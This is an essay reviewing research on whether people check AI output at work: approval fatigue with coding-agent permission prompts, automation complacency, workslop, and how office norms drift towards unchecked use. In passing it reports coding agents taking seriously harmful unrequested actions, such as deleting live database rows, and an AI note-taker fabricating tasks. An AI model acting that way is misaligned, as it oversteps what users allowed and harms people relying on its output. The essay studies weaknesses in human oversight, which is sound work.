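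Repeated checks can also miss the same errors, which makes them less useful than they look. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96%. If the second misses everything the first missed, the pair still catches only 80%, for twice the work. This can easily happen when a worker asks for a second check from an AI model with similar training, or from a colleague who relies on the same outdated document. Huang and colleagues assume that checks are independent when they extend their model to several rounds, so the extended model will overstate the benefit of further rounds wherever people keep missing the same errors.

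On harder tasks, an AI can be more likely to make errors and people can be less likely to catch them. Feigh cites a study in which seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. When both happen, multiplying the average error rate by the average detection rate overestimates how many errors checking will catch, particularly on the hard tasks that produce most of them.

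### When someone else pays

Even a worker who knows all four numbers may apply the rule to the wrong loss. Suppose an undetected error costs the company $400, of which the worker who let it through bears $20 in embarrassment and extra work. With the same $2 check, the worker has reason to check only if outputs are wrong more than 12.5% of the time, while the company would want a check at anything above 0.625%. Between those two rates, a sensible worker skips checks that the company would gladly pay for. (Paying workers to check is one remedy, and Huang and colleagues find that it shrinks the range of cases in which quality falls.)

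The best-known attempt to measure the burden on other people is a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. BetterUp, a company that sells coaching, surveyed US desk workers online with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. *The hidden cost of workslop* gives the sample as 1,150, though another BetterUp page says 1,004. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted that at least some of what they sent might be workslop.

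BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* reports that recipients of workslop spent nearly two hours on each incident, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, the sender's shortcut moves work to a colleague and increases the total time spent. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people if 40% of them are affected.

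These figures show that many people think they receive bad AI work, but are a weak basis for estimating what AI costs a company. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, quotes the survey question, which asked about work that respondents believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low quality or seemed to lack effort. According to the question, such work might be too long or might have "sounded different than normal." A correct but bloated memo would count, so the survey measures something broader than unchecked errors. Respondents could also be wrong about whether AI was involved.

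Collins mainly objects that the survey didn't compare AI work with work done without AI. People sent each other poor memos before chatbots existed, and those who now send workslop might have written something just as bad, or worse, themselves. The survey also covered only bad AI work, not the time saved by good AI work. Collins describes the two hours as a total for the month, whereas BetterUp presents them as the time per incident. The difference matters a good deal for the cost estimate, because at two hours a month, $186 would mean $93 an hour.

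BetterUp and Stanford have since extended the research to nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK, surveyed between September 2025 and March 2026. In BetterUp's *Workslop*, 44% of Canadian desk workers say they received workslop in the past month and 55% admit sending it. These figures are similar to the American ones, which suggests that workslop is not limited to American offices. They can't show whether workslop is increasing, because they come from a different country, and they don't provide the comparison that Collins says is missing.

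Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about good and bad practice when co-workers send them AI-assisted work. One theme was that senders should not leave skipped checks to the reader. Recipients who can't tell whether anyone has reviewed a document search it for signs, such as stock phrases. Adding a note that says "please verify" doesn't solve the problem, because the recipient still has to do the check that the sender skipped. Some employees said that the depth of a check should depend on what the work could break, which is close to the cost-benefit rule with the recipient's losses included.

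Sometimes the people harmed by an error are unable to notice it. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a project lead at a software company describes an AI note-taker that left out assigned tasks and turned passing remarks into tasks. Such notes may encourage people to skip the meeting, which leaves fewer people who can challenge the AI's version of it. The person who relies on the notes saves an hour, but a colleague may never learn of a task or may do one that nobody assigned.

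Workers seem to check more when an error would affect them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that workers valued AI drafts mainly after making them safe to send to a client. They checked and repaired the drafts, and sometimes abandoned them when the repairs weren't worth making. A small business that sends a client a bad document may lose the client, so its workers see a much larger share of *L* than an employee who passes a summary to a colleague.

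## Does routine approval dull attention to errors?

The cost-benefit rule treats *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, as fixed. But a person may catch fewer errors on the hundredth check than on the first, because the checks in between found nothing. People who never decide to stop checking could then come to accept outputs out of habit, still looking at every one but with less and less attention.

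### Automation complacency

Researchers described this problem in aviation and other automated work long before chatbots existed. They call it automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system that has usually worked less closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

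Suppose an office worker answers email while an AI agent compiles a report in another window. The emails need the worker's attention, but the report seems to progress well enough without it. Each time the agent succeeds, looking away has saved effort and done no harm, so the worker looks away more and is reading email when the agent eventually makes a mistake.

The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight. It leads people to miss problems the system did not flag and to follow wrong recommendations. Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, so reminding staff to check is unlikely to solve the problem.

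People who use AI agents describe something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another examined the AI's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

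### Why people miss rare errors

Even people whose only task is to look for something, like the airport inspectors in Feigh's comparison, tend to miss it when it seldom appears. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarized in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

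The rarity of targets seems to affect several steps of a search. People who rarely find anything lean towards answering that there is no target. They also decide sooner that a display is empty, often before they have looked directly at the target. When they do look at it, they are more likely to dismiss it as harmless.

Mind wandering may matter even more than how rare the targets are. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses rarity explained little once the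 researchers accounted for mind wandering.

Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering fully explains the misses, partly because some of their statistical comparisons were close. They also controlled only how rare the target was, not whether people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

Adding reviewers may not help when each of them misses most of the targets they are looking for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments with people who label data for AI systems. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced errors, but it failed in a condition where targets made up 10% of items and individuals missed more than half of them. This is because a majority vote misses a target whenever most of the reviewers do. If five independent reviewers each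 miss 30% of targets, a majority vote misses about 16%, but if each misses 55%, the vote misses about 59%.

These findings suggest that as AI systems improve, people will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but the total number they miss could still fall. At Wolfe's rates, 10,000 displays would produce 350 misses if half contained targets, but only 30 if 1% did. The total would rise only if the share of errors missed grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank.

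### The permission-prompt experiment

Coding agents are useful for studying routine approval because they ask for it often. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

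Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment comparing human approval with auto mode. Auto mode replaces approval prompts with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a dedicated test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

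Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. According to the table, the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

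Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with routine approval dulling attention, but testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so most of the problem was there from the start. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts in their other work, or some may not have understood the commands well enough to judge them.

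Anthropic's usage data show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them.

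Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not simply approve whatever Claude shows them. One plan can determine an hour of work, which makes it worth reading, while a single command usually matters little. But plans also give people more to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how well users find errors.

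Many users have also set Claude to ask for permission less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### How far to trust the result

The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have recognized the command as dangerous but approved it anyway because wiping a test environment would not hurt them. Developers are probably more careful with their own files, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for them. However, the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

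A second comparison comes from people's own work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. The agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's finding, but less strongly than if modes had been randomly assigned, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Flagged sessions are also unlikely to be typical.

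Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. The article that reports the experiment also announces auto mode as the new default, and says that business customers who adopt it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). It reports how many dangerous commands the people and the automated check each blocked, but not how many safe ones. A useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 89%, but it doesn't explain why 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

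The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people early and late in their sessions. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Suppose careful testers block 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 4%, however long they work. If the two groups are equally common early on, but almost everyone who passes 50 prompts is hasty, the average falls from 17% to about 5% without any change in anyone's attention. Randomizing when each tester saw the command would not remove this problem if careful testers seldom reached 50 prompts.

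Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a live service runs on. That advice makes sense if people read more carefully when more is at stake, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### Errors that give no warning

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study in which 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic tests provided, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

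Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%, much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But the tasks were very different. Participants here had to finish and hand over a piece of code, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in the middle of other work. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

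In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often of a kind that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code for a billing system ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognize what it meant.

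A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

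The same study also suggests that attention need not fade during a session. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain some of this improvement. Still, one participant described checking more thoroughly after discovering a failure in work that had seemed fine, and most people who approve AI output get no such feedback.

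### Do experienced users watch less, or watch better?

If an agent's success makes people complacent, we would expect them to supervise it less as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

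But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong or needs redirecting. In Anthropic's view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. The August experiment supports part of this argument. It shows how little approving individual commands can achieve, but not that people who watch from a distance catch more.

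The same figures also fit a loss of vigilance. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* comments that they "don't intervene much more often" than new ones. Part of the increase in interruptions could come from how they are counted. A new user can stop a bad command by refusing permission, but someone using full auto-approval has to interrupt the agent. If the figures leave out these refusals, people could be intervening less overall while interrupting more.

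Users don't always interrupt an agent because they are supervising it carefully. The most common reason Anthropic lists, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without examining its work. In 7%, users had received enough help to carry on alone. An AI model sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

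Anthropic offers other explanations for the trends. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The old default settings also pushed new users towards approving each action individually, so some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people changing a setting they never liked. Software is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance because people can test it before they release it, while a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract drafted by an agent.

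The most experienced users were also unusually frequent users. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Deciding between the two readings requires knowing how many errors people catch as they gain experience. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden defects, but skill in the programming language did matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. With only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of experience with agents, but it does not support the idea that frequent use makes people better at judging when to step in.

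In Anthropic's data from businesses that build their own products on its models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, so direct supervision may be least common on the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards.

### When the AI suddenly gets worse

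People whose attention has slipped might recover it once the AI starts making obvious mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) tested this by reanalyzing an experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with AI advice over 30 rounds. They picked a move alone, saw the AI's recommendation, then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's quality dropped from 80% to 20% after round 20.

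In the ten rounds before the drop, this group made a good final choice 69.6% of the time. In the five rounds after it, that fell to 20.8%, about what they would have scored by following every recommendation. It rose to 32.8% in the last five rounds. Their initial choices, made before they saw the advice, did not worsen by a comparable amount, so harder chess positions do not explain the result.

Liu also reports that only 8.3% of the participants whose starting score was high enough to analyze got back to at least 90% of it. This figure makes recovery look worse than it was, because the starting score included help from a good AI. Someone who noticed the drop at once and ignored all further advice would have returned only to the level they could reach alone. The five-round averages are better evidence of slow adaptation, though ten rounds is a short time to adapt. Recovery may also be harder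 in ordinary use than in the experiment, because occasional mistakes are much harder to notice than a sudden switch to mostly bad advice.

Liu's reanalysis of a study of 223 dermatology professionals, with an average of about 15 years' experience, shows that expertise only partly protects people from bad AI advice. When the AI was wrong, 51% of their initial judgments were correct, but only 44% of their final ones were. Non-experts judging art fell further, from 51% to 34%. General suspicion of AI would not have solved the problem, because the people in the art study who best resisted bad advice tended to do worse when the advice was good.

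## Do colleagues' habits make unchecked use normal?

A person's attention can fade regardless of what their colleagues do. But people at work also learn by watching each other, so one person's private shortcut can become what the whole office expects.

Suppose a new employee joins the office of the worker who sent the supplier summary unchecked. She sees summaries go out within minutes of a request. Her manager praises quick replies and never asks whether anyone compared a summary with the original. She has not heard of a mistake causing trouble. She may well conclude that nobody checks, and stop checking too. The next newcomer then has one more example to follow, although nobody decided that checking was unnecessary.

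*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) distinguishes descriptive norms (what people in a group do) from injunctive norms (what the group approves of). The newcomer infers what her colleagues do from their speed and what is approved of from her manager's silence, and she could be wrong about both. Some colleagues may check output at their desks, where checking looks like any other reading, and the manager may assume that everyone checks. People may overestimate how many of their colleagues skip checking, because speed is easier to see.

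### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers had warned that cold weather could cause the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, to fail. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules.

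Engineers had seen O-ring damage after earlier flights and tried to fix it, for example with extra putty. The shuttles kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance*, from University of Chicago Press, stresses that the people involved really believed nothing was wrong. By the eve of the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. A norm of accepting good-enough AI output puts a similar burden on anyone who wants to check it.

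Several writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that let AI systems take consequential actions based on untrusted output. Rehberger argues that these companies become less cautious because "it worked last time", and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinics, proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that clinicians who rarely encounter false AI statements gradually lose their skepticism.

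The most detailed application concerns companies that develop AI, not people who use it. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, list four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, warnings that never reach anyone with the power to act, and overseers who lose their independence. An ordinary office could easily have the first three. Deadlines discourage checking, and uneventful weeks seem to justify skipping it. A colleague who finds a wrong figure in a summary may quietly correct it, so the sender never learns of the error.

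Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it. Their historical cases are all disasters, because an organization that drops a precaution it didn't need seldom faces a public inquiry. The cases therefore show how drift can work, but not how often it ends badly.

The comparison with NASA is also imperfect. NASA's engineers could inspect the O-rings after a flight and see the damage, whereas people who don't check AI output usually don't see its errors. NASA's engineers also drifted from established standards, but in the study by Melbourne Business School, only two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Where no standard exists, colleagues' habits can become the standard, and unchecked use can become normal without anyone breaking a rule.

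### A model of peer influence

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, uses mathematics and a computer simulation to study how a group might stop checking. In the simplified version, people either use AI output unchecked or are careful. The share who use it unchecked, *u*, settles at a value that satisfies

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*)).

Here *s* is the strength of peer influence, so *su* is how much the current amount of skipping adds to its appeal. The letter *c* now stands for the advantage of being careful, apart from peer influence, and no longer for the cost of a check. The term θ is how consistently people choose the more appealing option. At 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the more appealing one. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts the result into a share between 0 and 1.

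If θ = 10, *s* = 0.6, *c* = 0.3 and 60% of people skip checks at first, peer influence is worth 0.36, more than the 0.3 advantage of being careful. Putting 60% into the right-hand side gives 65%, putting in 65% gives 71%, and the share keeps rising until it settles near 93%. If 40% skip checks at first, the share falls to 35%, then 29%, and settles near 7%. The same people with the same AI can therefore end up at either level, depending on whether the initial share is above or below 50%.

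In this version, a busy month could have lasting effects. If unchecked use starts at 7% and deadlines reduce the advantage of being careful (*c*) from 0.3 to 0.2, unchecked use climbs to about 98%. When the deadlines pass and *c* returns to 0.3, unchecked use falls only to 93%. Checking would not recover unless *c* rose above about 0.34. But two stable levels exist only when θ × *s* is greater than 4 and *c* is within a fairly narrow range, here from about 0.26 to 0.34.

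The full simulation is more realistic, and its results are less dramatic. In it, 400 simulated people repeatedly do a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check it. They learn whether an answer is correct only when they check it, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker, more favorable impression of the AI. Seeing others in their network skip checks makes skipping more appealing.

Biswas ran the main comparison with a poor AI on hard tasks. When peers' behavior influenced people's choices, overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a measure that counts an unchecked wrong answer as 1 and an unchecked partly correct answer as 0.5. The share of tasks checked fell from 29% to less than 1%. The results changed smoothly as Biswas varied the strength of peer influence, without jumping between two states. People who started with low trust in the AI reached the same outcome as those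 who started with high trust, so the busy month should have no permanent effect here. Biswas attributes the difference from the simple equation partly to variation among people and to their changing beliefs.

When the simulated people learned only from how well the AI had worked for their colleagues, their trust in it became more alike, but overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. Overreliance rose when colleagues skipping checks made it attractive in its own right to skip them.

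Biswas then tried to reverse the rise, with these results:

| Condition | Share of tasks checked | Loss compared with the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use is visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checks are strongly visible too | 100% | 0.07 |
| Influence of unchecked use is reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking is made cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checks visible reverses the rise because people then copy checking. But Biswas gave visible checking more than three times as much influence as visible skipping, and the recovery was only partial when visible checking had less influence. The poor result for making checking easier may also depend on the settings. In a separate analysis of poor AI on hard tasks, the effort required to check affected overreliance more than any other factor tested.

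These results come from a model. Biswas did not fit it to observations of real workers and calls its implications hypotheses. Biswas assumes that seeing others skip checks makes skipping more attractive, so the model can show what would follow from that assumption but not whether it is true.

### Do real people copy each other?

There is better evidence that people copy each other's use of AI than that they copy each other's checking. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, one doctor described a "herd effect" and said they might avoid the tool if many colleagues did.

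To test the effect of norms, Kornowicz and colleagues asked UK participants to imagine being a new analyst who sees that colleagues, or a superior, usually ask either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. The analyst then follows or ignores this example, and the client dislikes the resulting report. Participants reported more regret when they had gone against the norm. They generally regretted using AI more than asking a person, but less so when using AI was the norm. Whether the example came from colleagues or the superior made no significant difference.

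If skipping checks works the same way, people who skip them because everyone else does may regret a mistake less and learn less from it. But the experiment did not cover checking, and regret in an imagined job may differ from regret in a real one.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI advice and told them that an evaluator's ratings would help decide who was invited back at double pay. The evaluator saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they changed an answer to match the AI. Workers made such changes in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator couldn't see them and 26.2% when the evaluator could.

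People used the AI's advice less when their reliance on it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but didn't get more of them right, and they became no better at choosing when to follow the AI. An employer who displays how much each person relies on AI may therefore reduce that reliance without improving checking. The workers in Almog's study were worried about what an evaluator would see, whereas the simulated people responded to what they saw others do.

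Groups can also form norms that favor checking. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an analysis of online posts by software developers, found wide support for the rule "It's not AI's code, it's my code." Some teams required developers to review their own code before asking a colleague for a review, or refused to review submissions of more than 500 lines. People who post about bad AI code are probably stricter than average, so these rules may be less common elsewhere.

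Managers may encourage such norms. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) describes a survey of 20,000 people who use AI at work. Among the 16% with the most advanced habits, 83% said their manager set quality standards for AI work, compared with 57% of the others. The advanced group was also more likely to have teams that discussed such standards (54% against 29%). Microsoft sells AI tools, and the comparison can't show whether the standards made people more careful or careful people chose employers who had them.

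### Pressure, rules and concealment

Many workers feel pushed to use AI. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers feel pressure to use it. In an undated survey by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, described in eWeek's *AI at Work*, 75% of full-time professionals said their employer expected them to use AI, formally or informally.

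Workers can be pushed to use AI without being pushed to skip checks, but a demand for more output in the same time can encourage skipping them, because checking is easy to cut. In WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), a survey of 2,037 US workers who use AI, 51% said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time. WalkMe sells software that helps employees use other software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers, developers said that productivity pressure and colleagues who submit AI-assisted code without taking enough care over it both add to reviewers' burden.

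Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that half of AI users in a survey of 25,000 people had received no formal guidance or training. Almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Banning a tool doesn't necessarily stop people using it, and those who use it secretly can't easily ask a colleague to check the result.

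In the Melbourne study, over half of employees said they had avoided revealing their use of AI and presented AI content as their own. They may have had good reason to keep it quiet. The software company Atlassian asked 961 US office workers in spring 2026 to judge the same email, with or without a note that the writer had used AI. With the note, they rated the writer as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. The difference in perceived laziness almost disappeared among participants who said their workplaces celebrated AI use.

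In more recent surveys, workers seem more open about using AI. Nearly 80% of respondents to a separate Atlassian survey said they were open about it with their managers and colleagues. WalkMe found that the share who had passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The 2025 survey covered 1,000 US workers who use AI, according to SAP (2025), WalkMe's parent company, so the fall is too large to be sampling noise. But it may partly reflect a change in what people consider passing off. Once everyone assumes that a memo involved AI, sending one without saying so no longer feels deceptive. WalkMe says workers are becoming "more comfortable", and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, suggests that they now sincerely believe in their own skill.

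Greater openness about AI use could increase or reduce checking. Hidden shortcuts are harder for colleagues to copy, but also harder for them to correct. If people become open about using AI but don't say whether they checked the output, newcomers will see a lot of AI use and very little checking. Melbourne's finding that 66% have used output without evaluating it doesn't show whether they learned this from anyone.

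### How to test for a norm

A low rate of checking throughout an office is weak evidence of a norm, because everyone there may have the same deadlines or use the same reliable tool, or each person may have stopped checking for their own reasons. Careless people may also choose to work together. A test would have to change what people see their colleagues do while keeping the tool, the workload and the pay the same.

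An employer could randomly assign teams to see accurate reports of how often colleagues check AI output, how often they skip checks, or neither. Researchers would need to record whether each person opened the source or ran a test, since people's own accounts of checking are unreliable. They would also need to plant known errors to see how many the checks catch, and ask people what they think their colleagues do and approve of. If peer influence matters, people who see reports of how often colleagues skip checks should skip more themselves. Biswas suggests measuring this for each task, along with the time and effort checking takes and how trust changes after checked and unchecked use.

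A norm should also outlast whatever started it. Researchers could test this by removing the reports and seeing whether the difference between teams remains, especially among newcomers who never saw them.

Even then, a decline in checking might be a sensible response to better AI. Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from normalization in AI companies by looking at whether safety policies change in response to new safety information or to moves by competitors. An office could apply the same test to its own rules. It was probably learning if it relaxed them after measuring a fall in the AI's error rate, but Vaughan's account fits better if it relaxed them during a busy quarter and never restored them.

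## Do people check more carefully when the stakes rise?

People who skip checks on minor work, whether from habit or because their colleagues do, may still check when an error would have serious consequences. Whether people check high-stakes work more than minor work is a separate question from whether being used to skipping checks on minor work makes them check high-stakes work less than they otherwise would.

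A person can check more carefully when the stakes rise and still carry over a habit of not checking from routine work. Suppose an office worker checks 20% of routine summaries and 60% of contracts, but would have checked 80% of contracts if she hadn't spent a year sending unchecked summaries. She responds to stakes, but the habit has also reduced how often she checks contracts. Comparing her summaries with her contracts shows only the response to stakes. To detect the carry-over, a researcher would have to compare how often she checks contracts with how often a similar worker who never formed the habit does.

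### How people respond to stakes

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in which they controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Participants answered seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to the assistant could choose how much to consult it. On randomly chosen puzzles, hidden instructions made it give the obvious wrong answer with a confident explanation.

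The first experiment, with 359 people, did not vary the stakes. Participants with the AI assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Participants without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

The 79.8% overstates how often the AI changed someone's answer. The faulty assistant gave the answer that comes to mind first, so many participants would have given that answer anyway. The roughly 14-point fall in accuracy measures the harm better, although it also includes puzzles on which people never consulted the assistant.

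In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave raised the stakes for about half of the participants. This group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed it more than half the time. They also followed good advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from faulty advice.

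Some of the improvement was unrelated to AI. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the assistant, and pay and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy rose less on puzzles where the AI was faulty, from 30.7% to 45.5%. People apparently tried harder in general, but they were still less accurate with a faulty AI than without one.

When the stakes rise, people who can't tell whether an answer is right can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a football team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that AI models would probably get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash,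 was wrong almost every time.

In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. An answer was therefore worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. In one of these experiments, with 843 people, a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question:

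| | No stakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 32% | 41% |
| Declined to answer, AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no AI | 28% | 27% |
| Answered correctly, AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Requests for AI advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |

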